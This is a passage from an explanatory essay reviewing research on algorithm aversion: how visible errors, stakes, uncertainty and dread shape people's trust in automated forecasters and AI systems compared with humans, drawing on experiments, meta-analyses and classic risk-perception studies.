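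One possible reason is that people expect humans to improve. Participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but they thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a person will learn from an error and a formula will repeat it, the error is a stronger reason to reject the formula than the person. But that doesn't justify the bets in these studies, because people received no feedback during the paid rounds and had no chance to improve.

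In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied how participants earned their bonus. Those paid under a more forgiving standard, which rewarded any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, chose the model less often than those paid under stricter rules. The easier target raised their confidence in themselves but not in the model.

These studies do not directly compare watching a system with reading its failure rate. The researchers told participants that "thoughtful analysts" had built the model, but gave no figure for its accuracy. The control group therefore knew little about the model, and bet on it partly because they expected too much of it. In Study 3b, they expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. A stated error rate might have corrected that expectation before anyone saw a mistake.

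Also, a bad forecast cost at most a dollar, so the experiments show how people react to visible errors when severity is close to zero.

### Why a worse forecaster can look better

People might prefer the human forecaster because of how they judge the size of errors. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) propose that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before, an idea they tested in nine studies with 4,820 participants. An article on the research from Chicago Booth, the business school where both worked, explains that the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two seems larger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12.

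Someone whose felt penalty rises more and more slowly as an error grows (a concave function) will take risks for the chance of a perfect answer. Suppose a machine's bus arrival predictions are always wrong by exactly 4 minutes, while a human dispatcher is exactly right half the time and wrong by 9 minutes the other half. If a passenger feels a penalty of √e for an error of e minutes, the penalty is always 2 with the machine and averages 1.5 with the dispatcher. The passenger therefore prefers the dispatcher, even though the dispatcher's average error is larger, at 4.5 minutes.

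| | Machine | Dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Average penalty, √e | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average squared error, e² | 16 | 40.5 |

The passenger is happier with the dispatcher, even though the dispatcher is less accurate on average and makes much larger mistakes. The dispatcher's bad forecasts could be off by almost 16 minutes before this passenger would switch to the machine. At that point, the dispatcher's average error would be nearly twice the machine's.

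Many statistical models minimize squared error, which penalizes one large mistake much more than several small ones. A developer who trains a model this way may therefore avoid the large errors that bother users least while allowing more of the small errors that bother them a good deal.

In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) tested the idea further in 16 studies. In one, participants imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, and rated how happy they would be with errors of different sizes on a nine-point scale. Ratings fell by 2.3 points between a perfect prediction and an error of one petal, and by no more than 0.95 points for each additional petal of error.

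In another study, people practiced predicting the output of a "number machine" for 20 rounds. They then chose whether their own prediction or a statistical model's would determine a bonus of up to $1. For half of them, the model was always off by one. For the other half, it was exactly right half the time and off by two the rest. Both versions had the same average error and paid the same on average, but 51% of people offered the sometimes-perfect model used it, compared with 36% of those offered the model that was always off by one. During practice, participants' own predictions were off by 1.77 on average, and only 2% beat the model.

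The preference for perfect answers has limits. Given a choice between a model that was always off by one and a model that was perfect in two cases out of ten but off by four or eight in the rest, 92% chose the first. Most people care about the size of errors, but their aversion grows more slowly than the error does.

Uncertainty makes people less willing to rely on algorithms. Dietvorst and Bharti gave people forecasting tasks that varied in predictability, along with an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. According to Chicago Booth, more people chose their own predictions as uncertainty rose, even though the algorithm remained the better forecaster. Some knew the algorithm was better on average but chose their own predictions because they thought those had a better chance of being perfect.

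No algorithm can remove uncertainty that is part of the task itself. The researchers therefore conclude that winning people over in fields with such uncertainty "is not a case of waiting until technology improves" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*).

### Rare large errors and frequent small ones

Diminishing sensitivity leads people to prefer a system that is usually perfect and occasionally very wrong. Fear of the worst case has the opposite effect, making them willing to accept many small failures to avoid one enormous one.

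If people accept a fixed average penalty, and a failure of size s carries a penalty of sᵅ, the failure rate they tolerate is proportional to 1 / sᵅ. The exponent k in the formula c / sᵏ for the tolerated rate therefore equals α. Diminishing sensitivity means that k is below 1, and disproportionate fear of large failures means that k is above 1. If the penalty is the square root of the failure's size, a failure ten times as large has to be only about three times as rare.

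One of Dietvorst's experiments comes close to offering people a choice between frequent small errors and rarer, larger ones. Its 502 participants watched two models make nine predictions each. The first was exactly right six times and off by 3, 7 and 11 the other three times. The second was never exactly right but never off by more than 7. The bonus fell with the square of the error, so the second model paid about 6 cents more on average. Even so, 87% of participants chose the first.

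The first model also had the smaller average error, so people only had to give large errors less weight than they carried in the bonus calculation to choose it. The largest error in the experiment cost $1.21. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer rare disasters to frequent annoyances.

Which tendency is stronger probably depends on how quickly harm grows with the size of the error. For most people, a weather forecast that is off by 15 degrees does little more damage than one that is off by 8, but a surgical robot that cuts 15 millimetres from the right place may do far more than twice the damage of one that is off by 8.

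Suppose the two combine into a penalty of √e + w·e², where √e is the annoyance at being wrong, e² is the real damage, and w sets how much the damage matters. The bus passenger from the earlier example would still prefer the dispatcher if w were below about 0.02, and the machine if it were higher. Because damage grows with the square of the error, even a small weight on it can outweigh the appeal of a perfect answer.

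Diminishing sensitivity should therefore dominate when errors are mainly disappointing, the harm they can do is limited, and users judge each answer as right or wrong. Fear of the worst case should dominate when a large error can injure someone, bankrupt a firm or cause other irreversible harm. Dietvorst similarly warns that most of the 16 studies isolated people's feelings about error from other consequences, and that strong feelings about those consequences may change the result. For example, people are generally risk-averse with money, even though they seek risk in pursuit of accuracy.

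Dietvorst and Bharti apply their argument to medicine, investment and self-driving cars, but it fits driving less well. Nearly every car journey ends without a crash, whoever is driving, so the safest driver is usually also the most likely to provide a perfect journey. A desire for perfection could still matter if passengers count hesitant braking or a missed turn as an error.

### How trust changes after each success and failure

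In the forecasting studies, participants made one decision after seeing a series of results. People who use a system every day can revise their opinion of it after each task, and several experiments have tracked how they do this.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave 75 people a difficult memory test. Participants saw 150 pictures for two seconds each, then tried to pick the ones they had seen from 40 pairs. For each pair, they made a first choice, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of cases. The researchers told participants the aid was imperfect but not how often it failed.

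Trust rose by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points after a correct recommendation, depending on how the participant had done, and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong one. The fairest comparisons hold the participant's own answers constant:

| Participant's first and final choices | Change after correct advice | Change after wrong advice | Difference in size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | +1.6 | −4.2 | 0.66 |
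| Both right | +1.2 | −3.7 | 0.62 |

Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and values around 0.6 are conventionally considered medium to large. One failure lowered trust about as much as two or three successes raised it.

If a failure lowers trust by 3.7 points and a success raises it by 1.2, trust will grow over time only if the aid is right more than about 76% of the time. With the figures from the first row, the threshold is 72%. The final ratings fit this pattern. After 40 trials, trust averaged 57 with the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid.

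The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on the size of each change in trust. Participants ended up with more trust in a more reliable aid only because it failed less often. People can apparently learn something about an error rate this way without estimating it.

Earlier experiments found the same imbalance with much rarer failures. In a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, which Yang and colleagues review, people ran a simulated pasteurization plant where a pump failed twice in 50 trials. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. A 2012 study by Manzey and colleagues found a similar drop after one or two failures among 20 successes.

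Every failure in the memory test had about the same minor consequences, so the experiment shows how people keep count of failures, but not how many successes it would take to make up for one that hurt someone. Extending the arithmetic to a system that fails once in 10,000 tasks would suggest that a loss of four or five points hardly matters, but the experiment doesn't support that conclusion when a failure could injure someone.

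### Which errors cost the most trust

Trust fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led participants to abandon a correct answer, and by 3.7 points when they ignored the advice and kept the correct answer (d = 0.36), even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake both times. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out as well as by how good it was.

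Outcome bias could make people too tolerant of a system whose mistakes they usually catch. A pharmacist who catches nine wrong doses suggested by a program has reason to expect a tenth, but may discount the errors because none of them harmed a patient.

People also seem to judge a machine by what they could have done themselves. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when participants had first chosen the wrong picture, but by only 1.2 points when they had already chosen the right one (d = 0.53). Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when participants had first been right and by 4.2 points when they had been wrong, a small and only marginally significant difference (d = 0.24).

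A 2006 experiment by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson varied difficulty directly and found a clearer effect. People looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. Those whose aid made mistakes on easy trials trusted it less, and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, than those whose aid failed only on difficult ones. This makes sense if the same targets are easy for the aid and for people. In that case, an aid that misses an obvious target will probably miss a faint one too, as a human inspector would.

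Generative AI can solve a hard mathematics problem and then make a mistake that a child would notice. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux reported in 2025 that people nevertheless judge AI by human standards of difficulty. They treat failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence of poor overall performance, and success on a hard one as strong evidence of good overall performance. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, unhelpful answers reduced trust and future use more when they were less like what a person might have said.

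Someone may wrongly abandon a useful model after one silly answer, or wrongly trust it with routine work because it did something brilliant. Neither reaction reflects how severe the model's errors are. An absurd error is often harmless and easy to notice, while a plausible one may go unnoticed until it does damage.

Whether people prefer misses or false alarms depends on what researchers measure. In Li and colleagues' driving simulator, false alarms harmed reported trust less than misses did but harmed performance more. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms also harmed performance more in a monitoring task. False alarms made people slower to act on alarms and less willing to rely on the system when it was silent, whereas misses mainly reduced their reliance on the system when it was silent. Madhavan and colleagues, however, found similar effects for both kinds of error.

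The trust participants reported in Li's experiment is what one would expect if they considered severity. Missing an obstacle can cause a crash, while braking on an empty road is usually just a nuisance. But repeated false alarms also change behaviour, and a driver who has learned to ignore alarms may ignore a real one. So when a designer makes a system more sensitive to prevent its worst failure, the additional false alarms can undo some of the benefit.

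The timing of errors also affects trust. Desai and colleagues (2013) had people operate a robot whose automatic driving became unreliable at different points in a run, and measured their trust throughout. Early problems reduced trust, but ratings taken after the run did not show the loss. Such a loss could be decisive for a company introducing a new system, because some users will leave before later successes can restore their trust.

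### When people prefer the machine

People don't start out opposed to algorithms in every one of these experiments. In Study 1, almost two-thirds of the control group bet on the statistical model, although they knew little about it.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found a similar preference. Participants made an estimate, received advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a person, and could then revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This held for estimates about a picture and for forecasts of song popularity and of whether people would find each other attractive.

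The preference for the algorithm's advice weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied less on the advice than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered.

These results are easier to reconcile with those of Dietvorst and colleagues than the labels "appreciation" and "aversion" suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants received advice without first watching the algorithm make mistakes, which puts them in a similar position to the control group in Study 1. And when Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to bet on either the model or themselves, they were using the comparison that Logg and colleagues found least favourable to algorithms. (Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecast, instead of making them take it or leave it, also makes them more willing to use it.)

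A much larger body of evidence points to other conditions. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) combined 163 studies, with more than 80,000 participants in total, that compared people's reactions to AI and to humans. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), people preferred AI when they thought that it was more capable than humans at the task and that the task did not require attention to individual circumstances. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer the human.

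A visible error can make the AI seem less capable, which removes the first condition. It has less effect on the second. A patient may accept that a program is better at recognizing skin cancer and still want a doctor who will consider her particular case. A lower error rate would not address that concern, unless she wants a doctor because she thinks the program's average accuracy doesn't apply to her.

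People were also more favourable to AI when researchers measured their attitudes rather than their behaviour, according to MIT Sloan. Surveys may therefore overstate how readily people will use a system, even when respondents demand strict safety.

Averaged over many situations, the preference for humans over AI is fairly small. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a separate analysis of consumer research with 76,142 participants, puts it at a Cohen's d of 0.21. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than one to an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. The analysis also argues that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it.

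The average effect is small, but effects in particular cases may still be large. The average combines results from people who had just watched a system fail and people who had only read a description of one, and it covers choices about songs as well as choices about medical care.

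## Whether higher stakes make people reject a more accurate machine

Mistakes in medical decisions can be far more serious than mistakes in choosing songs, but the two tasks also differ in how much personal judgement they seem to need and who normally provides it. To find out whether severity itself puts people off a machine, researchers have to keep the machine's accuracy fixed and change what happens when it fails.

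If people minimized expected loss, higher stakes would not make them reject a more accurate machine. Suppose a machine fails 30% of the time, a human expert fails 40% of the time, and any failure does harm s. The expected loss is 0.3s with the machine and 0.4s with the human, so the machine is better at every level of severity, and its advantage of 0.1s grows with the stakes. Fear of ruin doesn't change this, because both options have the same worst outcome and the machine makes it less likely. Such fear can justify a preference when the worst outcomes differ, as between many $10 failures and a rare $1 million one.

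### Grave tasks and trivial ones

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Filiz, Judek and colleagues offered this choice to 143 students at a German university. Each student played a businessperson deciding whether a specialized computer program or human experts would provide one of six services. Three services were grave (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) and three were trivial (matchmaking on a dating site, choosing recipes for cooking boxes and forecasting the weather).

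The program succeeded 70% of the time and the human experts succeeded 60% of the time. A success earned the student €4 in every scenario, so choosing a human expert cost 40 cents on average. A card drawn from a pack of ten determined the outcome. Seven of the cards paid out for students who had chosen the program, and six paid out for those who had chosen a human expert. The students could see the cards.

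The researchers expected students to think harder about grave decisions and therefore choose the program more often. Instead, 49.3% chose the human in the grave scenarios, compared with 29.2% in the trivial ones (p = 0.014). Students also rated the gravity of their scenario from 0 to 10. Each additional point lowered the share choosing the program by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 0.5 to 7.3).

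That slope explains only about half of the gap. The average rating was 9.0 for the grave scenarios and 6.5 for the trivial ones. That difference should lower the program's share by about 10 points, but the share fell by 20 points. Students' ratings may have been too rough to capture the full effect of gravity, or the scenarios may also differ in something else that puts people off a machine.

Several explanations are possible. The three grave tasks can injure people or take away their freedom, so they raise moral questions that a weather forecast doesn't. Students may also have thought that programs were already good at forecasting the weather and still poor at driving, regardless of what the instructions said. The students also didn't consider all the trivial scenarios trivial. They rated the gravity of recipe selection at 7.87, not far below the 8.68 they gave criminal case files.

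To look for other explanations, the researchers divided the six scenarios into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. The split by gravity produced the largest difference. The split by how widely the task is already automated fell just short of significance (p = 0.056), and the splits by familiarity and by the need for human skills such as empathy showed no significant difference. This check can't separate gravity from any other feature that the three grave scenarios share, such as danger to third parties. A better test would vary the gravity of a single task, and the researchers suggest comparing scans for a life-threatening condition with scans for a less serious one.

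### Changing only the consequences

In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) asked 150 students to imagine managing a large company and to choose between a respected management consultant, who was right in 60 cases out of 100, and a computer program that was right in 70. Half of the students read that the decision would barely change turnover and profit. The other half read that success would bring a significant improvement, while failure could destroy the company. Students in both groups earned €1 for a successful decision.

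When little was at stake, 17.3% of students chose the consultant, compared with 30.7% when the company's survival was at stake (p = 0.056). If the stakes made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about one in 18 experiments of this size. The p-value is just above the conventional 0.05 threshold, and a common correction for small samples would raise it to 0.085. But the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, and testing only in that direction would halve the uncorrected p-value.

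Uncertainty about the effect's size matters more than the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 27 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one twice as large as the students showed. The experiment gives the 2023 finding some support, but it cannot establish the effect on its own.

Among the 99 business students, the gap was wider: 36.2% chose the consultant when the stakes were high and 11.5% when they were low (p = 0.008). The researchers suggest that these students may have been more familiar with business decisions. But they made up two-thirds of the sample, so their answers do not independently confirm the main result. Among the remaining 51 students, the difference was in the opposite direction, with six of 28 choosing the consultant at high stakes and seven of 23 at low stakes. Familiarity might explain a weaker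 effect among engineers, but not a reversed one. Because these groups are so small, chance probably explains much of the difference, and testing whether familiarity strengthens the effect would require a separate experiment.

*Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment in which 200 students earned money in a tedious coding task and then chose between a robo-adviser and a human expert for an investment. Half received a €5 note and had a 30% chance of losing €3 of it with the robo-adviser, or 40% with the human. The other half received €2 and had a 70% chance of gaining €3 with the robo-adviser, or 60% with the human. Both groups therefore had the same odds of ending up with €5 rather than €2.

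People chose the human more often when they could lose money (23%) than when they could gain it (9%). The researchers had expected the threat of a loss to push people towards the machine, which was the better option. The possible final payments were identical in both cases, so the difference came from how the decision felt.

| Experiment | Human chosen, less serious version | Human chosen, more serious version | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
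|---|---|---|---|
| Six services, 2023 | 29.2% | 49.3% | 20 (4 to 36) |
| Company decision, 2026 | 17.3% | 30.7% | 13 (0 to 27) |
| Own earnings, 2024 | 9% | 23% | 14 (4 to 24) |

The three experiments produced consistent results, but they all come from the same laboratory. The last two also ran during the same two weeks in 2024, and some students may have taken part in both. Researchers elsewhere, using different methods, have found a smaller effect of severity.

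### Studies that point to other causes

In *To err is human, not algorithmic*, Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) asked people to react to a story about John, who had been wrongly refused either a job or a mortgage. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm had made the error and how badly it affected him, and analysed the answers of 709 people.

On a five-point scale, participants found the error less acceptable when an algorithm made it than when a human did (2.59 against 2.81). They were also much more willing to stop using the algorithm than to fire the human (3.38 against 2.44). Greater severity did not significantly widen either gap. Severity affected responses to humans and algorithms differently only in participants' wish to improve the decision maker. They were less keen to retrain a human whose error had serious consequences, but their wish to improve the algorithm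 was the same whether or not the consequences were serious.

This counts against the idea that severe failures always make people harsher on machines than on humans. It doesn't directly contradict the German experiments, because participants in this study were judging an error that had already happened, and they weren't offered a more accurate option that they could reject. Only four of the 16 versions of the story had a human decision maker, which also made small differences harder to detect.

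Acceptance also depends on the type of task. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, based on four online experiments with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide*, the same researchers explain that people credit machines with logic but not with emotion or intuition, and so expect them to do worse at tasks that people approach with feeling.

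One of the field studies used two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. According to Boston University's summary of the research, people were more likely to click on the one claiming that objective, quantifiable data was the best way to choose a partner. A bad date would be equally bad whichever advertisement someone clicked, so severity can't explain the difference in clicks.

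Subjectivity doesn't easily explain the 2023 result. Matchmaking is highly subjective, yet it was one of the trivial scenarios, in which most students chose the program. Still, Castelo and colleagues' findings are a good reason to distrust any comparison of stakes that also changes the task.

### When the human option is safer

In a delegation game described in *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents* (Liehner, Brauner and colleagues, 2021), 43 people each made 108 decisions about whether to have a package delivered automatically or manually. The automated vehicle succeeded in 60%, 80% or 100% of cases. Its failures could harm the vehicle alone, other people's property, bystanders, or both bystanders and property. Manual delivery could not hurt anyone.

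| What a failure could harm | Share of deliveries automated |
|---|---|
| Only the vehicle | 64% |
| Property | 73% |
| People | 36% |
| People and property | 42% |

Manual delivery never failed, so people who refused the machine were choosing the more reliable option. The game therefore provides no evidence about irrational aversion, but it shows how people combine the frequency and severity of failures. When the vehicle was perfectly reliable, participants used it for 83% of deliveries even with people in its path. The reported averages imply that this share fell to about 13% when the vehicle could fail.

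Expected loss also implies that severity should matter more as failures become more common. But in interviews, participants said that no amount of money could justify injuring someone, which sounds more like a fixed limit than a calculation. The game didn't test whether they would hold to this limit when failures are rare, because the vehicle's failure rate was either zero or at least one in five deliveries.

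In Liehner and colleagues' study, manual delivery alternated between paying 10% more and 10% less than the vehicle's expected profit, so a player who cared only about money would have had a reason to refuse even a perfect vehicle about half the time. The researchers found it notable that participants did not fully rely on the perfect vehicle and suggested that people may undervalue automation, but the payment scheme is a simpler explanation.

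### High-risk domains across many studies

Two meta-analyses published in 2025 show how reactions to AI vary across a wider range of tasks. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 comparisons between AI and humans, covering more than 119,000 people. Overall, people accepted AI slightly less than humans, by 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers then estimated how acceptance changed with each feature of the AI and its task while holding the others constant:

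| Feature | Change in acceptance of AI (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|
| People see the AI as more capable than humans | +0.48 | <0.001 |
| The AI acts instead of advising | −0.34 | <0.001 |
| The task involves sensitive personal data | −0.23 | 0.018 |
| The task involves moral judgement | −0.20 | 0.021 |
| The outcome affects people other than the user | −0.06 | 0.59 |

Harm to others, the factor closest to what the grave scenarios had in common, made no significant difference. But the analysis recorded only whether other people would be affected, not how badly, so it did not directly test severity. The result for moral tasks suggests that people may be reacting to the kind of decision as well as to the damage it could do.

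The other meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal*, found that people responded more negatively to AI in transportation and public safety than in business and management. Fear of severe failures could explain this, but so could the AI's physical form. People also reacted worse to robots and other AI with a physical form than to AI assistants or plain algorithms, and self-driving cars have a physical form, unlike sales forecasts. In medicine and law, people may want someone to consider their individual circumstances, which Qin and colleagues found to be a common reason for preferring a human.

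*Not all AI is created equal* also found that aversion had approached zero in the most recent years and that effects were smaller in more realistic studies. The German experiments fit the first trend. Overall, 39% of students chose the human in the 2023 study, run in November 2020, compared with 24% and 16% in the two experiments from spring 2024. The tasks also changed, so the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes, but the earliest figures could exaggerate how many people would refuse a better machine today.

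### Is it a tragedy?

Filiz and colleagues call their 2023 result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people most often rejected the more accurate machine where it could do the most good. The phrase refers both to how often people reject the machine and to how much harm that does.

The harm would be concentrated in grave tasks even if people rejected machines equally often in all tasks. Choosing the human over the machine raises the chance of failure by 10 percentage points. At the rates of aversion in the 2023 study, this adds 4.9 failures per 100 grave decisions and 2.9 per 100 trivial ones. If a grave failure is 1,000 times as harmful as a trivial one, aversion does about 1,700 times as much damage in grave tasks. With equal rates of aversion, it would still do 1,000 times as much, so severity contributes more to the difference than the disputed effect of stakes on aversion.

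It is less clear that the students were making a mistake. Choosing the human cost them 40 cents whether the subject was a brain scan or a lunch, and no patient could be harmed. Some may have chosen the human to express the view that doctors should read scans, since doing so cost them so little. Filiz and colleagues doubt that paying €8 instead of €4 would have changed much. But Li, Lai and Wang found that acceptance of AI was 0.36 standard deviations higher in studies that offered participants extra rewards, so choices with little or no money at stake may overstate how many people would reject a machine when the outcome mattered.

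Students who took the scenario seriously could also have had reason to prefer the human if they doubted the program's 70% success rate. The visible cards left no doubt about the odds of being paid, but someone imagining a real hospital might treat the success rate as a manufacturer's claim. Anyone who thought the true rate was below 60% should have chosen the human. Doubt can explain the effect of stakes only if it is stronger when the stakes are higher. That is plausible for self-driving cars compared with weather forecasts. It is less obvious in the company experiment, where the program was the same in both versions, though a manager might reasonably want better evidence before risking the whole company on it.

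Students may also have wanted someone to hold accountable for a failure. In Renier and colleagues' study, participants held the human more accountable than the algorithm for the same error (3.85 against 3.23 on a five-point scale). The researchers also cite earlier work in which patients preferred a human's medical recommendation partly because they could more easily shift responsibility to a person. A manager whose company collapses may find it easier to defend having followed a respected consultant than a program. The manager could therefore have a good reason to choose the consultant even though the company is more likely to survive with the program.

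Students may also have expected the machine's failures to be worse than the human's. The instructions gave each option's failure rate but not the severity of its failures. If the program's failures do over a third more harm on average, the human has the lower expected loss, because 0.3 × 4/3 = 0.4. The harm from a failure also varies more in high-stakes tasks. A badly chosen recipe leads to a disappointing dinner whoever picked it, but a driving error can dent a bumper or kill a family. Someone who suspects that machines make stranger mistakes than people therefore has more reason to worry about a machine driving a car than choosing a recipe.

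Some people may object to the machine on moral grounds. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list moral or emotional reactions to being judged by an algorithm among the causes of aversion, alongside a desire for control and a belief that human experts have unique knowledge. Li, Lai and Wang cite work by Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) showing that people object to algorithms making moral trade-offs because they expect the algorithms to consider only consequences. Greater accuracy would not satisfy someone who thinks no program should help decide whether a defendant goes to prison.

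These possibilities affect what a company or regulator should do. Filiz and colleagues recommend advertising medical and investment algorithms in neutral words instead of unnecessarily pointing out the general risks. That might increase use, but if people doubt the accuracy figures or fear worse errors, it doesn't address their concern. It could also lead to the kind of poorly informed acceptance that Taebi warns about.

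### An experiment that could separate the explanations

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes people who think an algorithm is less able from people who simply dislike choosing it. In its preregistered experiment, participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. A better experiment on stakes could apply the same distinction to a task with consequences.

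It would use one task, such as reading a scan, and randomly vary whether a missed diagnosis means a week of discomfort or death. The program would be right 70% of the time and the doctor 60%, as before. Some participants would make the basic choice, while others would receive one additional piece of information or a different incentive:

| Possible reason for choosing the doctor | What the experiment would change | Result that would support it |
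|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the 70% | Show an independently checked record of both options, and pay participants for accurately estimating each success rate | The effect of stakes disappears among people who believe the program is better |
| Wanting someone to answer for failures | Make the same named doctor responsible whichever option they choose | The effect shrinks when the doctor is responsible for both |
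| Expecting worse errors from the program | State that both options' failures do exactly the same harm | The effect shrinks when the harms are equal |
| Having little to lose by choosing the doctor | Make a failure cost more real money in the high-stakes version | The effect shrinks when the cost rises with the stakes |

If people still rejected the program more often at high stakes after all four changes, the "tragedy" reading would be much stronger. The remaining objection would probably be moral or emotional, and the researchers could ask participants directly whether a program should make such decisions at all.

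Such an experiment would need far more people than the earlier ones. With 75 students in each group, the company experiment had about an even chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points at the 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting that gap would require about 160 people per group. Testing whether just one of the changes in the table eliminates the gap would require more than 1,000 people in total.

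## Dread and the fear of catastrophe

In the experiments on stakes, each choice affected one patient, one passenger or one company. An autonomous system could also kill many people at once, for instance if a faulty update reached a whole fleet of robotaxis. According to Rheinberger and Treich's *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016), nuclear engineers began to argue in the 1970s that society tolerates everyday hazards but worries far more about possible catastrophes. If this is generally true, people could reject a machine because of its worst case even when its expected loss is low.

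### Perceived risk and the number of deaths

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups to judge the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, motorcycles and nuclear power. One group consisted of experts, and the other three were laypeople: students, members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organization) and members of the Active Club. According to *Rating the Risks*, participants gave the item they thought least risky a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 200 meant 20 times as risky as the least risky item.

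The researchers had technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that they seemed to take "risk" to mean annual deaths. Laypeople's ratings followed the estimates only moderately. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the experts thought it much less risky.

One possible reason is that laypeople misjudged the number of deaths. *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate how often some causes of death occur and underestimate others, partly because some deaths are easier to remember or imagine. Warning participants about these biases did not help them correct their estimates.

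Slovic and his co-workers concluded that nuclear power's perceived potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between its death toll and its perceived risk. They asked people to estimate the number of deaths in an average year, and then how many times higher it would be in a disastrous one. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year.

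This doesn't yet show that people give catastrophes extra weight. With the official figures, the worst credible accident adds less than 0.002 expected deaths a year. Someone who thinks the accident would kill 100,000 people and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year gets 100 expected deaths a year by the same calculation. That person disagrees with the engineers about the facts but may weigh probability and harm the same way they do.

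### Nine ratings and two factors

Fischhoff and colleagues looked for other influences on perceived risk in a 1978 study of 76 people from the League of Women Voters sample. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe the method in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) and repeat it with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

Participants rated each of the 30 hazards on nine seven-point scales. Six covered how voluntarily people take the risk, how immediate its effects are, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how far skill or care can prevent harm, and how new the risk is. The last three covered whether the risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel "great dread", and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

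Many of these ratings are correlated. For example, hazards that people face voluntarily also tend to seem controllable. Factor analysis uses these correlations to replace a long list of scales with a few underlying factors. A scale's "loading" on a factor is its correlation with that factor, which is strong near 1 or −1 and weak near 0.

Two factors accounted for about 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013. One is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood and slow to take effect. The other is dread, though its content changed between the studies:

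| Characteristic of the hazard | Loading on dread, 1978 | Loading on dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be fatal | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Felt as dreadful | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Kills many at once | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Involuntary | 0.03 | 0.65 |

Fischhoff and colleagues named this factor "severity" in 1978, when it mostly reflected whether a mishap would be fatal. By 2013 it also included lack of control and, to a lesser extent, lack of choice. Slovic found a similar mixture in larger studies during the 1980s. His 1987 review, *Perception of Risk*, reported that dread was the more important of the two factors. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strongly people wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they wanted.

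The 2013 data support only part of that. Hazards that people dreaded more did seem riskier to them, and people's risk ranking of the 30 hazards had changed little in 35 years (rank correlation of 0.83). But perceived risk no longer predicted how much safer people wanted a hazard to be. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.75 in 1978, depending on the group, but about 0.2 and not statistically significant in 2013.

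Dread and the demand for safety were loosely connected, as five of the hazards show. The last column gives the average answers of two groups, one of which had first rated risks and the other benefits. A figure below 1 means people would have accepted more risk than there was.

| Hazard | Dread (1–7) | Personal control (1–7) | Kills many at once (1–7) | Times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
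| Nuclear power | 5.3 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 2.5–2.7 |
| Surgery | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.6–3.4 |
| Commercial aviation | 4.5 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 0.7–0.8 |
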